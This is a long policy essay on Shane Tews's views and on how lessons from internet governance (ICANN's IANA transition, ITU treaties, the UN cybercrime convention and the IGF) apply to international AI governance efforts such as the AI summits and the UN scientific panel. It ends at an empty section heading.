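# Shane Tews on What Internet Governance Teaches About Global AI Governance

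## Shane Tews, ICANN and the end of US oversight of internet addresses

Shane Tews is a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington, and a former executive of Verisign, the company that runs .com. She writes about technology policy and hosts a podcast on it. A good part of that work is now about AI, but she spent most of her career on internet governance, the shared rules and technical decisions that keep the internet working across borders. She uses that experience to judge plans for governing AI internationally.

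Much of what Tews saw concerns ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a California non-profit that coordinates domain names and internet addresses. The US government oversaw part of ICANN's work under a contract until 2016. In March 2014 it announced that it planned to let the contract end, and people argued for the next two and a half years about whether other governments would take over its role. Tews took part in that debate, which is the best-documented example of her thinking about who should run a global technology.

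In an autumn 2025 interview, Forcepoint's *Navigating AI Policy*, Tews said that she had been to more than 50 ICANN meetings and that the AI debate feels like "an adjacent discussion to discussions I've had in the past". The parallel she drew was mostly about jurisdiction. At Verisign she had to explain to legislators how the internet would work across state and then national borders, and she sees the state-border problem coming back with AI. She added that rules should aim at an outcome, because when a rule locks in a particular technology, everyone soon looks for ways around it.

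### Her career and her interests

Tews's first job, according to a biography on ICANN's site, was in the White House under George H. W. Bush, where she was a deputy associate director in the office that deals with the cabinet. The Internet Governance Forum's *Shane Tews* page lists her next few jobs: legislative director for Gary Franks, a Republican congressman from Connecticut, then director of government relations at Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group, and then lobbyist for the Distilled Spirits Council. By her own account she came to the internet in 2001, when Verisign hired her. She rose to vice president for global policy and put the company's case to governments in the US and abroad. The summary of a 2026 podcast, Carlton Fields' *No Password Required*, describes her explaining the internet to members of Congress who stared back blankly.

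Verisign has more at stake in ICANN than almost any other company. It sells .com registrations under a contract with ICANN and maintains the master file at the top of the domain name system. Berin Szoka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, said in 2016 that Verisign's valuation of about $9 billion depended on getting the .com contract renewed.

After Verisign she moved into consulting, which she has combined with think-tank work ever since. During the transition debate she was chief policy officer of 463 Communications, later Vrge Strategies, which advises high-tech organizations on internet policy, according to ITIF's *Shane Tews* page. She also runs her own firm, Logan Circle Strategies. Her biographies at ICANN and the Internet Governance Forum do not list its clients. She chairs the board of TechFreedom, sits on the board of SeedAI, and used to sit on the board of the Information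 Technology Industry Council, a trade association.

Tews's position matches the interests of the companies she has spent some 25 years working for or advising. She defends arrangements in which companies take part in decisions alongside governments, whereas a treaty body would exclude them. Readers should know this, though it doesn't make her arguments wrong, and plenty of people with no such clients agree with her.

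### Who runs what

Computers find each other by number. The Stimson Center explains that the domain name system translates the names people type into those numbers. The system is a hierarchy with the root zone at the top. This fairly small file lists every top-level domain (such as .com, .org and .fr) and the servers that hold the directory for each. Almost no one on the internet can reach a top-level domain that is missing from the root zone.

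Keeping that file is one of the IANA functions, named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The others are handing out large blocks of internet addresses and keeping registries of the technical values that internet protocols use. ICANN has performed these functions since 1998, but it does not write the protocols. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers whose standards are voluntary, does that, as Cerf set out in *ICANN's Role in the Internet Governance System* when a panel reviewed ICANN's place in 2014.

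The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, where states hold the votes. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual meeting convened by the UN and open to anyone. It discusses policy but makes no binding decisions. In an article excerpted on the Benton Institute's *Shane Tews* page, Tews wrote that more than 2,000 delegates from 83 countries attended the 2016 meeting in Mexico. The US has its own version, IGF-USA, which lists her as a co-chair that year.

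ICANN, the IETF and the IGF follow, in different ways, the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, civil society, academics and governments all take part and governments have no exclusive control. The ITU is under intergovernmental control, and only states vote or sign. For example, Danielle Kehl (2015) of the Open Technology Institute told a House committee that she had attended the IGF as a member of civil society but went to the ITU's 2014 conference in Busan as a member of the US delegation.

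### One change to the root zone

If Afnic, the French association that runs .fr, wanted to replace one of its name servers before October 2016, the change had to go through four steps.

1. Afnic sent the request to the IANA staff at ICANN.
2. The staff confirmed that the registered contacts for .fr agreed to the change, and tested whether the new server answered correctly.
3. ICANN passed the request to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the branch of the US Commerce Department that held the contract. NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its own procedures and authorised the change.
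4. Verisign edited the root zone file, signed it cryptographically so that anyone could detect tampering, and distributed it to the operators of the root servers.

The third step disappeared in 2016. ICANN now sends the change straight to Verisign, under an agreement between the two.

Supporters of the transition called NTIA's role clerical, and it usually was. But a US official could in principle have refused to add a country's domain or approved its removal, and no other government had that power. The contract also gave NTIA leverage. According to the Daily Signal, the agency used that leverage to good effect in 2012, when it put the IANA work out to bid.

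### The handover

Larry Strickling, who ran NTIA, said that ever since ICANN began in 1998, the US had intended its own role to be temporary. He said many stakeholders found the American presence reassuring, while many countries resented it as American control of the internet. Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance in June 2013 made that resentment more dangerous. The contract had nothing to do with the surveillance, but according to The Daily Signal, Washington feared that allies who had helped it keep the ITU out of internet governance might now change sides. In *Maintaining U.S. Leadership on Internet Governance*, Megan Stifel (2017) wrote that the US also wanted to show emerging countries it was serious about private-sector leadership.

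NTIA announced its plan on 14 March 2014 and asked ICANN to convene the people who would draft a replacement. Under NTIA's conditions, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Protecting Internet Freedom and American Interests*, the proposal had to support the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, satisfy the customers of the IANA services and preserve the openness of the internet. NTIA also ruled out "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution". After complaints from Congress and business, it said it would renew the contract if the proposal fell short.

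The drafting ran on two tracks. On the first, the customers for names, numbers and protocol values designed a new legal entity to do the IANA work under contract to ICANN, as Steve DelBianco (2016) of the trade group NetChoice told the Senate. The second dealt with ICANN itself, and with who could discipline its board if the US no longer oversaw it. A working group of 28 members and 203 participants took this on, and by March 2016 it had held 209 meetings and calls and exchanged 12,430 emails, according to the Heritage Foundation's *ICANN Transition Proposal*.

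Its answer was the "Empowered Community", a legal vehicle through which ICANN's constituent groups can remove individual directors or the whole board, reject budgets and block changes to the most important bylaws. Many participants had wanted the community to have more power. California law lets a non-profit have members with statutory rights, and Szoka argued that membership would have given the community the right to approve budgets, which is stronger than a right to reject them. The board refused to accept membership. Jonathan Zuck of the app developers' association ACT, who worked on the compromise but had preferred membership, replied that some groups were nervous about having to incorporate to become members, and that the bylaws now gave the community the powers that mattered most.

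The Commerce Department approved the plan on 9 June 2016, as Information Today's *U.S. Government Accepts IANA Transition Proposal* (2016) reported. Opposition remained in Congress, where Senator Ted Cruz of Texas treated the transition as zero-sum, with countries such as Russia and China gaining whatever power over ICANN the US gave up. Six Republican senators co-sponsored his bill to stop the transition and 21 House Republicans signed a similar one, according to a Texas Tribune article reproduced on Domain Name Wire (2016).

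Paul Rosenzweig (2016) raised more specific worries at Cruz's hearing that September. He warned that no enforceable mechanism guaranteed American control of .gov and .mil, and that other governments would have more influence in the new ICANN than in the old one. He also doubted that the Empowered Community was well placed to oversee ICANN's staff. Finally, he made the fair point that if NTIA's role was ending because governments make suspect managers, the same suspicion should apply to a larger group of governments.

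The free-market groups linked to Tews disagreed about the transition. TechFreedom's *Extension & Partial Transition Needed to Address Remaining Questions* listed twelve sets of concerns and asked for a delay. ITIF supported approval in *The IANA Transition Is Not Perfect, But Congress Should Approve It Anyway* (2016). Tews has served on the boards of both organisations, so her own view can't be inferred from either position.

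Four state attorneys general sued at the last minute, and a judge in Texas ruled against them on the afternoon of 30 September. The contract expired at midnight, as Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reported.

### What Tews argued at the time

Her articles from these years survive as excerpts on the Benton Institute's site, and in them she sounds more worried than her later reputation as a champion of the ICANN model might suggest. Responding to the March 2014 announcement, she objected that there was no public plan for who would take over the root zone. She was also afraid of censorship. Senator Jay Rockefeller had just praised NTIA's decision, a day after sending the administration a letter suggesting that ".sucks" should stay out of the root. She wrote that foreign governments had sent similar letters for years, but that until then nobody had thought censorship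 through the root was a real possibility.

That account makes the old system look a little better than it was. In 2005, after complaints from religious groups in the US, the head of NTIA wrote to ICANN asking it to delay .xxx. Politics still influenced decisions about the root under American oversight, but it was mainly American politics.

A few weeks later, Tews discussed NetMundial, a conference on internet governance in Brazil that was open to all stakeholders. WikiLeaks had published a draft of its outcome document before the conference began. Tews found the draft's principles hard to fault, but she questioned who would carry them out and guessed that governments would.

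After ICANN's London meeting that summer, she discussed the long dispute over .wine and .vin, in which European governments wanted protection for wine-growing place names. She argued that France should pursue that in trade talks. She doubted that governments willing to bring a commercial dispute into a technical body could be trusted to leave the IANA functions alone. This is her most concrete example of what she feared, but it somewhat weakens her case because the dispute took place while the US still held the contract. Zuck made the same point more generally in 2016, when he said that the dangers people attributed to the transition already existed without it.

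In *ICANN's accountability and transparency mechanisms need to be in place*, Tews still accepted that oversight should pass from the US government to the global community, but she argued that ICANN's accountability reforms had to come first. The US served as a "backstop", and a multistakeholder body had to be ready to replace it before the contract ended. In *The key to keeping the Internet free after the IANA transition*, she added the condition she seems to have cared about most, that the IANA functions remain a technical operation in the hands of "engineers without political agendas".

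The process largely followed the order she wanted, since the new bylaws were in place before the contract lapsed. It is less clear whether she thought them good enough. These articles appear to predate the finished plan, and when it was debated at IGF-USA in July 2016, she was the moderator. According to a digest of that panel hosted by Brown University, she asked whether the panelists had dealt with "mission creep", given that a body set up for technical coordination now had a document that covered human rights and proxy fights. When DelBianco pointed out that internet providers use ICANN's root by choice, she asked whether it should stay voluntary. A moderator's questions are weak evidence of her beliefs, though the one about mission creep fits what she had written two years before.

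DelBianco argued that if providers were free to take their root from somewhere else, the community's real protection was its ability to leave, and NTIA had almost no power to lose. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics replied that if NTIA's role mattered so little, nobody would be fighting over it. He saw American involvement as an implicit guarantee behind the system and wanted a clawback so that the US could restore it if things went wrong. DelBianco objected on diplomatic grounds that if the US kept its oversight role a bit longer, it would lose the undecided "middle governments" and give Russia and China their best argument for UN control.

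AEI itself took a harder line in June 2016. The Washington Examiner's *AEI* (2016) story was headlined "AEI: U.S. must keep Internet control" and quoted a new paper on cyberspace policy, according to which the US must not "give up or in any way weaken its veto". The headline probably overstates the paper's position. The quoted passages assume a "new post-transitional IANA" and call for an independent entity to supervise it. The veto also appears to be the one in ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, where a single country's objection can block consensus advice, rather than NTIA's sign-off on the root.

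The Examiner names no authors. The paper is very likely *An American Strategy for Cyberspace*, a report that the Benton Institute's *Taking cyber power seriously* attributes to several scholars at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) without listing them. AEI's *Global Internet Strategy* (2015) page names Tews as one of three leaders of a project that was to produce a report of this kind. Leading the project does not make her an author, so it is safer to attribute the demand about the veto to AEI than to her.

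### ICANN without the contract

The opponents did not give up at once, but the US never took the contract back. David Redl, the Trump administration's nominee to run NTIA, got past Cruz's hold on his nomination by promising to assemble experts on "unwinding" the transition, according to the R Street Institute's *U.S. government should not reverse course on internet governance transition*. The Brookings version of the article warned that a reversal would signal to the world that governments should run the internet, and that China and Russia would quickly assert their claims.

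Cruz's prediction looks wrong so far. The hardest test came in early 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, when Ukraine's government asked ICANN to remove .ru from the internet. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. The request was close to the "political lever" that Tews had worried about in 2014, and no US official had a say in ICANN's decision. This is only one case, and a request backed by more governments would have been a harder test. Rosenzweig's fear about .gov and .mil has not come true either, and the US government still runs both.

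The doubts about ICANN's internal accountability have held up better. Stout and Szoka had wanted the US to wait for the completion of a second round of reforms, which covered questions such as jurisdiction. ICANN's board adopted the recommendations for that round only in November 2019, three years after the contract ended. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (2022), written by people who had helped prepare the transition, still listed the implementation status of the required reforms as something for the community to review.

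In April 2020, ICANN's board blocked the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, about two weeks after California's attorney general had urged it to. The attorney general, who has authority over California charities, thus supplied some of the outside pressure that critics had doubted the Empowered Community could exert. According to an essay on CircleID, that same legal status is a defect, because a resource the whole world depends on is governed by private US non-profit law, without the public-law duties of fairness and inclusion that would normally come with such a role.

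The supporters' largest hope was that ending US oversight would reduce the pressure for intergovernmental control. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, ICANN had argued that a complete transition would weaken the case for handing its work to the ITU. Gordon Goldstein, an investment executive on the 2016 panel, expected China to keep promoting the intergovernmental model whatever the US did. He was right. Both Russia and China have kept pressing for a larger UN role.

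Perhaps neither outcome depended on the transition. The Brookings article noted that the IANA functions do not directly affect how much influence authoritarian governments gain. In 2026 Arielle Roth, a successor of Strickling's at NTIA, cited China's national firewall and Iran's shutdown of the internet during protests as examples of how governments now control speech online. Both governments acted on networks inside their own borders, where a change to the root zone would have made no difference.

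## United Nations negotiations on the internet and cybercrime

In the ICANN debate, Tews feared that governments would take over the root zone. They would be most likely to try this at the UN. China proposed an international internet organisation and an internet treaty there as early as 2003, as Fidler (2013) recounts in *Internet Governance and International Law*. Tews thinks that when Russia asks the UN for such rules, it wants a pretext for cutting its own citizens off from the rest of the internet. Two treaties that Russia pushed for, one finished in 2012 and the other signed in 2025, show how far that suspicion is justified.

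### Dubai, 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations are a 1988 treaty on how national telephone networks connect to each other. In December 2012 the ITU held a conference in Dubai to update the treaty. Its secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, said the conference would not deal with internet governance, but some governments' proposals did. Russia wanted the treaty to give states "equal rights to manage the Internet", including the right to assign names and addresses and take them back, which would have put governments in charge of ICANN's work. Another proposal would have made the sender of internet traffic pay for its delivery, so a company like YouTube would have owed money to foreign networks that carried its videos.

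Neither of those made it into the treaty. What the conference did adopt was vaguer:

- Article 5A tells states to try to keep international networks secure and robust.
- Article 5B tells them to take measures against "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", meaning spam.
- A new clause on scope covers "authorized operating agencies", which the US thought would bring in private internet providers.
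- Resolution 3, which is non-binding and sits outside the treaty, calls for all governments to have an equal role in internet governance.

These are less harmless than they look, because a government that blocks spam has to decide which messages count as spam. Fidler also pointed out that Russia and China treat the content of communications as a possible security threat, so a duty to secure networks could give them legal cover for censorship. CFR reported that Terry Kramer, who led the US delegation, had already attacked "invasive" proposals that would let governments manage what people see and write online.

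Of the 144 delegations that could vote, 89 signed, among them Russia, China, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia and many African countries. The other 55, including the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and the EU members, remained bound by the 1988 text, so the revision left two versions of the treaty in effect.

Opponents of UN control now remember Dubai as a narrow escape. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes it as a vote by more than 50 countries against changes that would have asserted ITU control of the internet. This overstates what the refusals to sign achieved, because Russia's article had failed before anyone signed, and Touré was right that the revised treaty never mentions the internet. Lawfare's *WCIT-12* set out to debunk the "hysteria" at the time, and argued that the decline of ordinary telephone service was making the old treaty, and perhaps the ITU, irrelevant. The more serious worry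 was that the treaty would help governments justify censoring networks inside their own borders, which they could already do without it.

### The cybercrime convention

Many Western countries already belonged to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime that Russia refused to join. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to draft the global treaty that Russia wanted instead, with the US and EU countries opposed. Five years later it adopted the text without a vote, and the new treaty opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

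Countries that ratify the UN cybercrime convention must outlaw acts including hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. They must give their police powers to preserve and seize data and to collect some of it in real time. They must also help each other gather electronic evidence for any offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the offence doesn't involve computers.

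Much of the criticism is about that last duty. Suppose Thailand and Ireland had both ratified the convention, and a company stored messages in Dublin from someone accused in Thailand of insulting the king. The convention would cover a Thai prosecutor's request for those messages because the offence carries up to 15 years in prison. Ireland could refuse because the act is not a crime there or because it believed Thailand was punishing a political opinion. But the convention leaves that decision to Ireland, and two governments that jail their critics could use the same procedure to help each other.

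The case for the convention is that criminals work across borders and the police mostly can't. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, cite billions of cyberattacks on Indonesia and want it to ratify before criminal syndicates get ahead of the law. Indonesia signed that September. Lai (2026), in *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*, lists online scams, online gambling and child pornography among the crimes at issue. The need for cooperation is real, especially for countries outside the Budapest Convention, which have fewer ways to get evidence from abroad.

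### What Tews said about it

Soon after the signing, the hosts of the Forcepoint podcast asked Tews about it in the second part of their interview. She said she hadn't seen the news but would first check whether China and Russia had signed, and if they had, her answer would be no. She said that when those two sign something together, it probably means "we" didn't win, and added, "I'm sure I'm not going to like it." After learning that the US had not signed, she said that sounded about right.

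Her reason was that Russian diplomats had been good, early on, at presenting their proposals as self-defence. They said they were only protecting the homeland and needed the UN's help to keep intruders out. In practice, she said, they were "walled gardening their own citizens away from the traditional global Internet". A walled garden is a closed service whose owner decides what the people inside can reach.

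Good evidence supports this account of Russia's aims. Brookings' *The most important election you never heard of* reported that the leaders of Russia and China signed an agreement in June 2021 on preserving each state's right to regulate "the national segment of the internet". Russia had already passed a law that lets its regulator filter and reroute traffic centrally.

But Tews was mostly describing a different negotiation, in a UN working group on cybersecurity that discussed how states should behave towards each other online. A separate committee drafted the convention, which deals with criminals. Nothing in the convention provides for a national segment of the internet, but the two negotiations are easy to confuse because Russia promoted both.

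Tews was fine with the stated aim of protecting people from scammers. She also wanted to know whether Thailand had signed, because she considers it the worst place for this kind of crime. If the aim is to catch scammers, the signatures that matter most are those of the countries they operate from, no matter how little anyone trusts those governments.

### How good is her rule of thumb?

Russia and China did sign, so Tews's answer would be no. The rule has been a good guide to US decisions, since Washington refused both the Dubai treaty and this one. It also identifies treaties that began as Russian projects.

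It is much weaker on what a treaty contains. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’*, Russia asked for a treaty that covered "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but the final treaty covers hacking and fraud. Iran tried to delete a human rights safeguard near the end of the talks and lost the vote 102 to 23. Russia now plans to ratify with reservations, which suggests it did not get everything it wanted.

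Democracies also signed the convention. The European Union, Britain, France and Australia did so in Hanoi, although EU countries, Britain and Australia had refused the Dubai text. Estonia, which is wary of Russia, became the 78th signatory in June 2026, the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Эстония подписала Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026). By October, 95 countries had signed, according to a Russian prosecution official quoted in *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026) by Sputnik Việt Nam, a Russian state outlet.

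Tews's rule doesn't account for why they signed. Some presumably thought the safeguards were good enough, and some may have wanted to take part when the members decide how the convention works. Following a rule based only on Russia and China would also mean rejecting nearly every treaty that aims to include the whole world. For instance, the US, Russia and China all belong to the earlier UN conventions on organised crime and corruption.

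The rule may hold up better at the next stage. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating a protocol to the convention, which could add new crimes. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees it as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. Tews's suspicion will look much better founded if the protocol includes the offences that Russia failed to get into the convention.

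Nobody knows yet how the convention will work in practice. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and in September 2026 a Vietnamese deputy foreign minister was still urging governments to speed up, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh* (2026). States also failed in January 2026 to agree on how far civil society groups may take part in the meetings that will oversee it. They disagree about how long observers' accreditation should last, when observers may speak, and whether anyone may refer to the situation in a particular country, according to Anjum and Abdalla's *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026). If such references were banned, an observer might be unable to name a government that was misusing the convention. Advocates of the multistakeholder model expect this kind of problem when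 only states write the rules.

### Walls that other governments want

Russia is the extreme case, but Tews told Forcepoint that she thinks the world is moving towards state-controlled walled gardens. She objects to the milder versions on practical grounds. On a visit to Sri Lanka, she met people who were enthusiastic about building a national cloud to keep the country's data at home. She expected them to end up buying some company's cloud services. She asked where a fairly small island would find the electricity for a large server farm, and said the answer was Australia. She later learned that the plan's main promoter came from a consulting firm. She sees the same confusion in US states that want to keep their residents' data within state lines.

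The story illustrates why Tews wants rules to start from an outcome rather than a technology. But it is an anecdote, and it doesn't show that keeping data in the country is always pointless. A government might accept the extra cost to keep its records out of reach of foreign courts.

Tews is more trusting when the security argument comes from Washington. She has never installed TikTok, because friends who had chaired congressional committees told her not to, and she said she didn't even know why. She was openly sceptical of the later deal to move the app's US business to American control. Still, she accepted "it's a national security issue" from people she knew, while she rejects much the same claim from Moscow. This distinction may well be sensible, given what each government does with the power, but it means her judgment depends on who makes the claim.

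Beyond this interview, Tews has little on record about the subject. She hosted a podcast episode on the "splinternet", the possible break-up of the internet along national lines, but the expert on it was Nick Merrill of the University of California, Berkeley, according to AEI. Another episode, AEI's *Global internet governance*, featured the former US ambassador David Gross and Dustin Loup of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open internet. The guests' views are not evidence of hers. She also does not appear to have published anything on the UN negotiation, the one that least fits her rule.

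### The IGF becomes permanent

That negotiation was WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its outcome by consensus and made the IGF permanent. The US and Europe had long wanted permanent status for the IGF, which had operated on temporary mandates since 2005. China and Russia also agreed, which under Tews's rule should have been a sign of defeat.

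Governments only narrowly reached consensus, though. The best account is DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*. DENIC runs .de, Germany's top-level domain, so it has a stake in the multistakeholder model. It reports that governments objected to 55 of the 127 paragraphs and that two late drafts failed. On the night of 16 December the objectors agreed not to ask for a vote, which allowed the text to pass by consensus, and in return they could state their reservations before it passed.

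Russia and some developing countries had wanted a governmental track inside the IGF, with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. That would have turned an open discussion forum into something more like the ITU. They got a paragraph asking the IGF to facilitate dialogue between governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Not everyone on that side wanted censorship. Global Partners Digital (2025) noted complaints from the G77, a bloc of developing countries, that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly make the decisions that affect its members. Tews's rule doesn't address that grievance, which would remain even if Russia and China withdrew from the debate.

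The US government was a bigger problem for the IGF's supporters than Tews's rule suggests. It had voted against a preparatory resolution in April, and in December it indicated that it would probably call for a vote, which would have broken the consensus. Leading American technology companies then wrote to the State Department asking it to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. The US spoke last, distanced itself from many paragraphs and let the text pass. It is therefore not obvious who "we" are when Tews asks whether we won, because American companies and their government started out on different sides.

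DENIC counts 51 references to stakeholders in the text, up from 22 in the 2005 agreement, and considers this progress. I would give the count less weight than the fact that governments did not let anyone else attend the final talks, even as silent observers. The IGF also still lacked secure funding.

### Doha, 2026

In November 2026, the ITU held its plenipotentiary conference, which sets its agenda every four years, in Doha. CEPA had warned beforehand that authoritarian governments would try to extend the ITU's remit and start work on a treaty with global rules for AI. Some participants were also reviving the dispute from the Dubai conference. In January, an ITU group had discussed contributions from Belarus, Tajikistan and Russian telecom companies on revising the 1988 regulations and calling another conference like Dubai, according to RCC (2026), a regional body for communications administrations.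 Two days before the Doha conference began, a group of African countries proposed changes to how the ITU reviews those regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*.

The ITU elections went well for the US. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American secretary-general, had beaten a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25 in 2022, as Fung reported in *US defeats Russia in a battle to control the future*. This time she ran unopposed and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Russia again failed to win a leadership post, while China won seats on the ITU's council and radio board.

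Alexander (2026) concludes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that open fights over internet governance are fading, and she credits much of this to the IANA transition. She may be right, but she managed that transition for the US government and wrote a week before the conference ended.

The governments reached a modest agreement on AI. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists priorities that include support for international AI standards, secure and interoperable use of AI, and help for developing countries to build skills, but it does not list an AI treaty.

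The outcome on internet governance is harder to find out. The Internet Society, whose Washington chapter Tews was chairing in 2022 according to IGF-USA, had opposed new treaty talks and a bigger role for the ITU in internet names and addresses. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, but the ITU's closing announcement left out how they had settled those proposals, as CircleID noted in *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Only authorised ITU users can read the provisional text, whereas anyone could read the ICANN working group's emails while it was drafting the accountability rules for the transition.

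## AI summits and the United Nations' AI bodies

Governments have mostly discussed AI outside the ITU, first at a series of summits that Britain began in 2023 and then in two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Tews has spoken briefly about the summits, and AEI has published a critique of the UN bodies. Tews proposes beginning with voluntary guidance, as the internet did. That approach would suit some of AI's problems, but probably not the most dangerous ones.

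### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Tews told Forcepoint two years later that she had thought this was "kind of smart". In her view, Britain wanted companies to set up in Britain first, under light guidance that would ease them into the EU and perhaps bring the US along too.

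The second summit was in Seoul in May 2024, though Tews said it was in Singapore. She may have been thinking of a separate conference on AI safety research held there in April 2025. When the Trump administration took office and backed out, she was "actually okay with that", because many of the proposals looked to her like "nanny state rules" for a technology that had been available for barely a year. She also sympathised with Britain's new prime minister. She said he dropped most of the Bletchley agenda because the country couldn't afford it, and looked for ways to use AI in government instead.

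The summits didn't make any rules, so it is unclear which ones Tews meant. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the series was meant to strengthen the science of AI risk, give companies a place to present their safety frameworks and build towards international cooperation. Her complaint better fits President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. She may have confused the order with the summits. Britain also kept more from the Bletchley summit than she implies, since the safety institute it founded the month of the summit still tests advanced models, now as the AI Security Institute.

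The later summits moved away from safety. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, credits Bletchley with a shared vocabulary for the risks and Seoul with a commitment to a network of safety institutes in ten countries and the EU. The Paris summit in February 2025 was mostly about investment. According to CFR's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Neither the US nor Britain signed the closing declaration. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 focused on the Global South. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and early signs suggest it will return to safety.

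Oweke concludes that the summits attracted attention and money but struggled to turn promises into coordinated, lasting results. If he is right, the US avoided few obligations by backing out, and Tews had less reason to be relieved than she thought.

### Guidance "as the Internet does"

Tews wants domestic regulators to aim at outcomes and start from existing laws. She told Forcepoint that anything illegal stays illegal when someone does it with AI, so "we don't need brand new laws for artificial intelligence". She would look only for what she calls the delta, the places where legal language written for an analog world no longer fits. She turns to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as her authority on this. In the same Forcepoint interview, however, she called for a national data protection law.

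Tews expects AI rules to differ between countries such as France and Liechtenstein, much as traffic laws differ between Washington, D.C., which has banned right turns on red, and neighboring Virginia, which still allows them. She prefers to start with guidance, "as the Internet does", in the form of rules of the road that have not been hardened into standards.

The first half of this prescription works poorly across borders, because existing law can't fill a gap between two countries if it doesn't cover both. If criminals use a model from one country to attack a hospital in another, the hospital's government may have no way to reach the developer who released the model without safeguards, even though it has laws against hacking. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that the existing patchwork of rules can both create and worsen such harms.

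The second half understates how strict the internet's standards are. IETF standards are voluntary but exact, and people follow them largely because a computer that formats its messages differently gets no reply. By contrast, a company that ignored guidance on testing AI models would still have a working product.

Tews raised the hardest problem, "who are we willing to follow?", and left it open. Her next sentences were about the IETF's work on AI crawlers, so she may have been thinking of its engineers. They have obvious standing to say how a website should address a crawler, but much less to say how dangerous a model must be before its developer should withhold it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* notes that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. Guidance works best after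 people have at least agreed on who should set the safeguards.

Tews's case for internet-style guidance on AI still rests on a few minutes at the end of one podcast, and her public comments in 2026 add little to it. In June she recorded an episode of *Scaling Laws* (2026) on cybersecurity, jobs and education with Kevin Frazier, who runs an AI law programme at the University of Texas. They discussed a new executive order from Trump, under which developers of the most capable models may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. In the abridged transcript, *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* (2026), Tews asks whether the voluntary framework could become coercive. Frazier answers that a future administration could praise the companies that take part and publicly criticise those that don't. That is a real difficulty for anyone who favours guidance over rules,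 but the argument is Frazier's. Her October discussion, *Can We Verify Age Without Giving Up Our Privacy?* (2026), was about age checks.

### What the UN created

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly, acting by consensus, established a scientific panel and an annual meeting. Its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits both to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't join. The panel's main job is to write an annual report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. The United Nations' *FAQ* says more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries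 applied. The co-chairs, whom the members elected in March 2026, are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, academics and civil society attend, and the two co-chairs write a summary. The Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce anything.

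Apart from its ministers' segment, this looks much more like the IGF than the treaty body she distrusts. Governments also kept the panel more independent than its best-known predecessor, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments review the IPCC's drafts and approve its summaries, whereas the AI panel's findings need no UN approval. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports in CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more over the choice of experts, but richer countries refused.

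The next steps in the UN process give Tews more reason for suspicion. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations among governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. Those feed into a wider review of the UN's digital agreements, due between October 2027 and August 2028. Oweke writes that member states could then shut the whole project down, add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or begin work on a legal instrument. Work on a legal instrument would be close to what Tews fears. Some states tried something similar with the IGF during WSIS+20 and largely failed.

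### Geneva, July 2026

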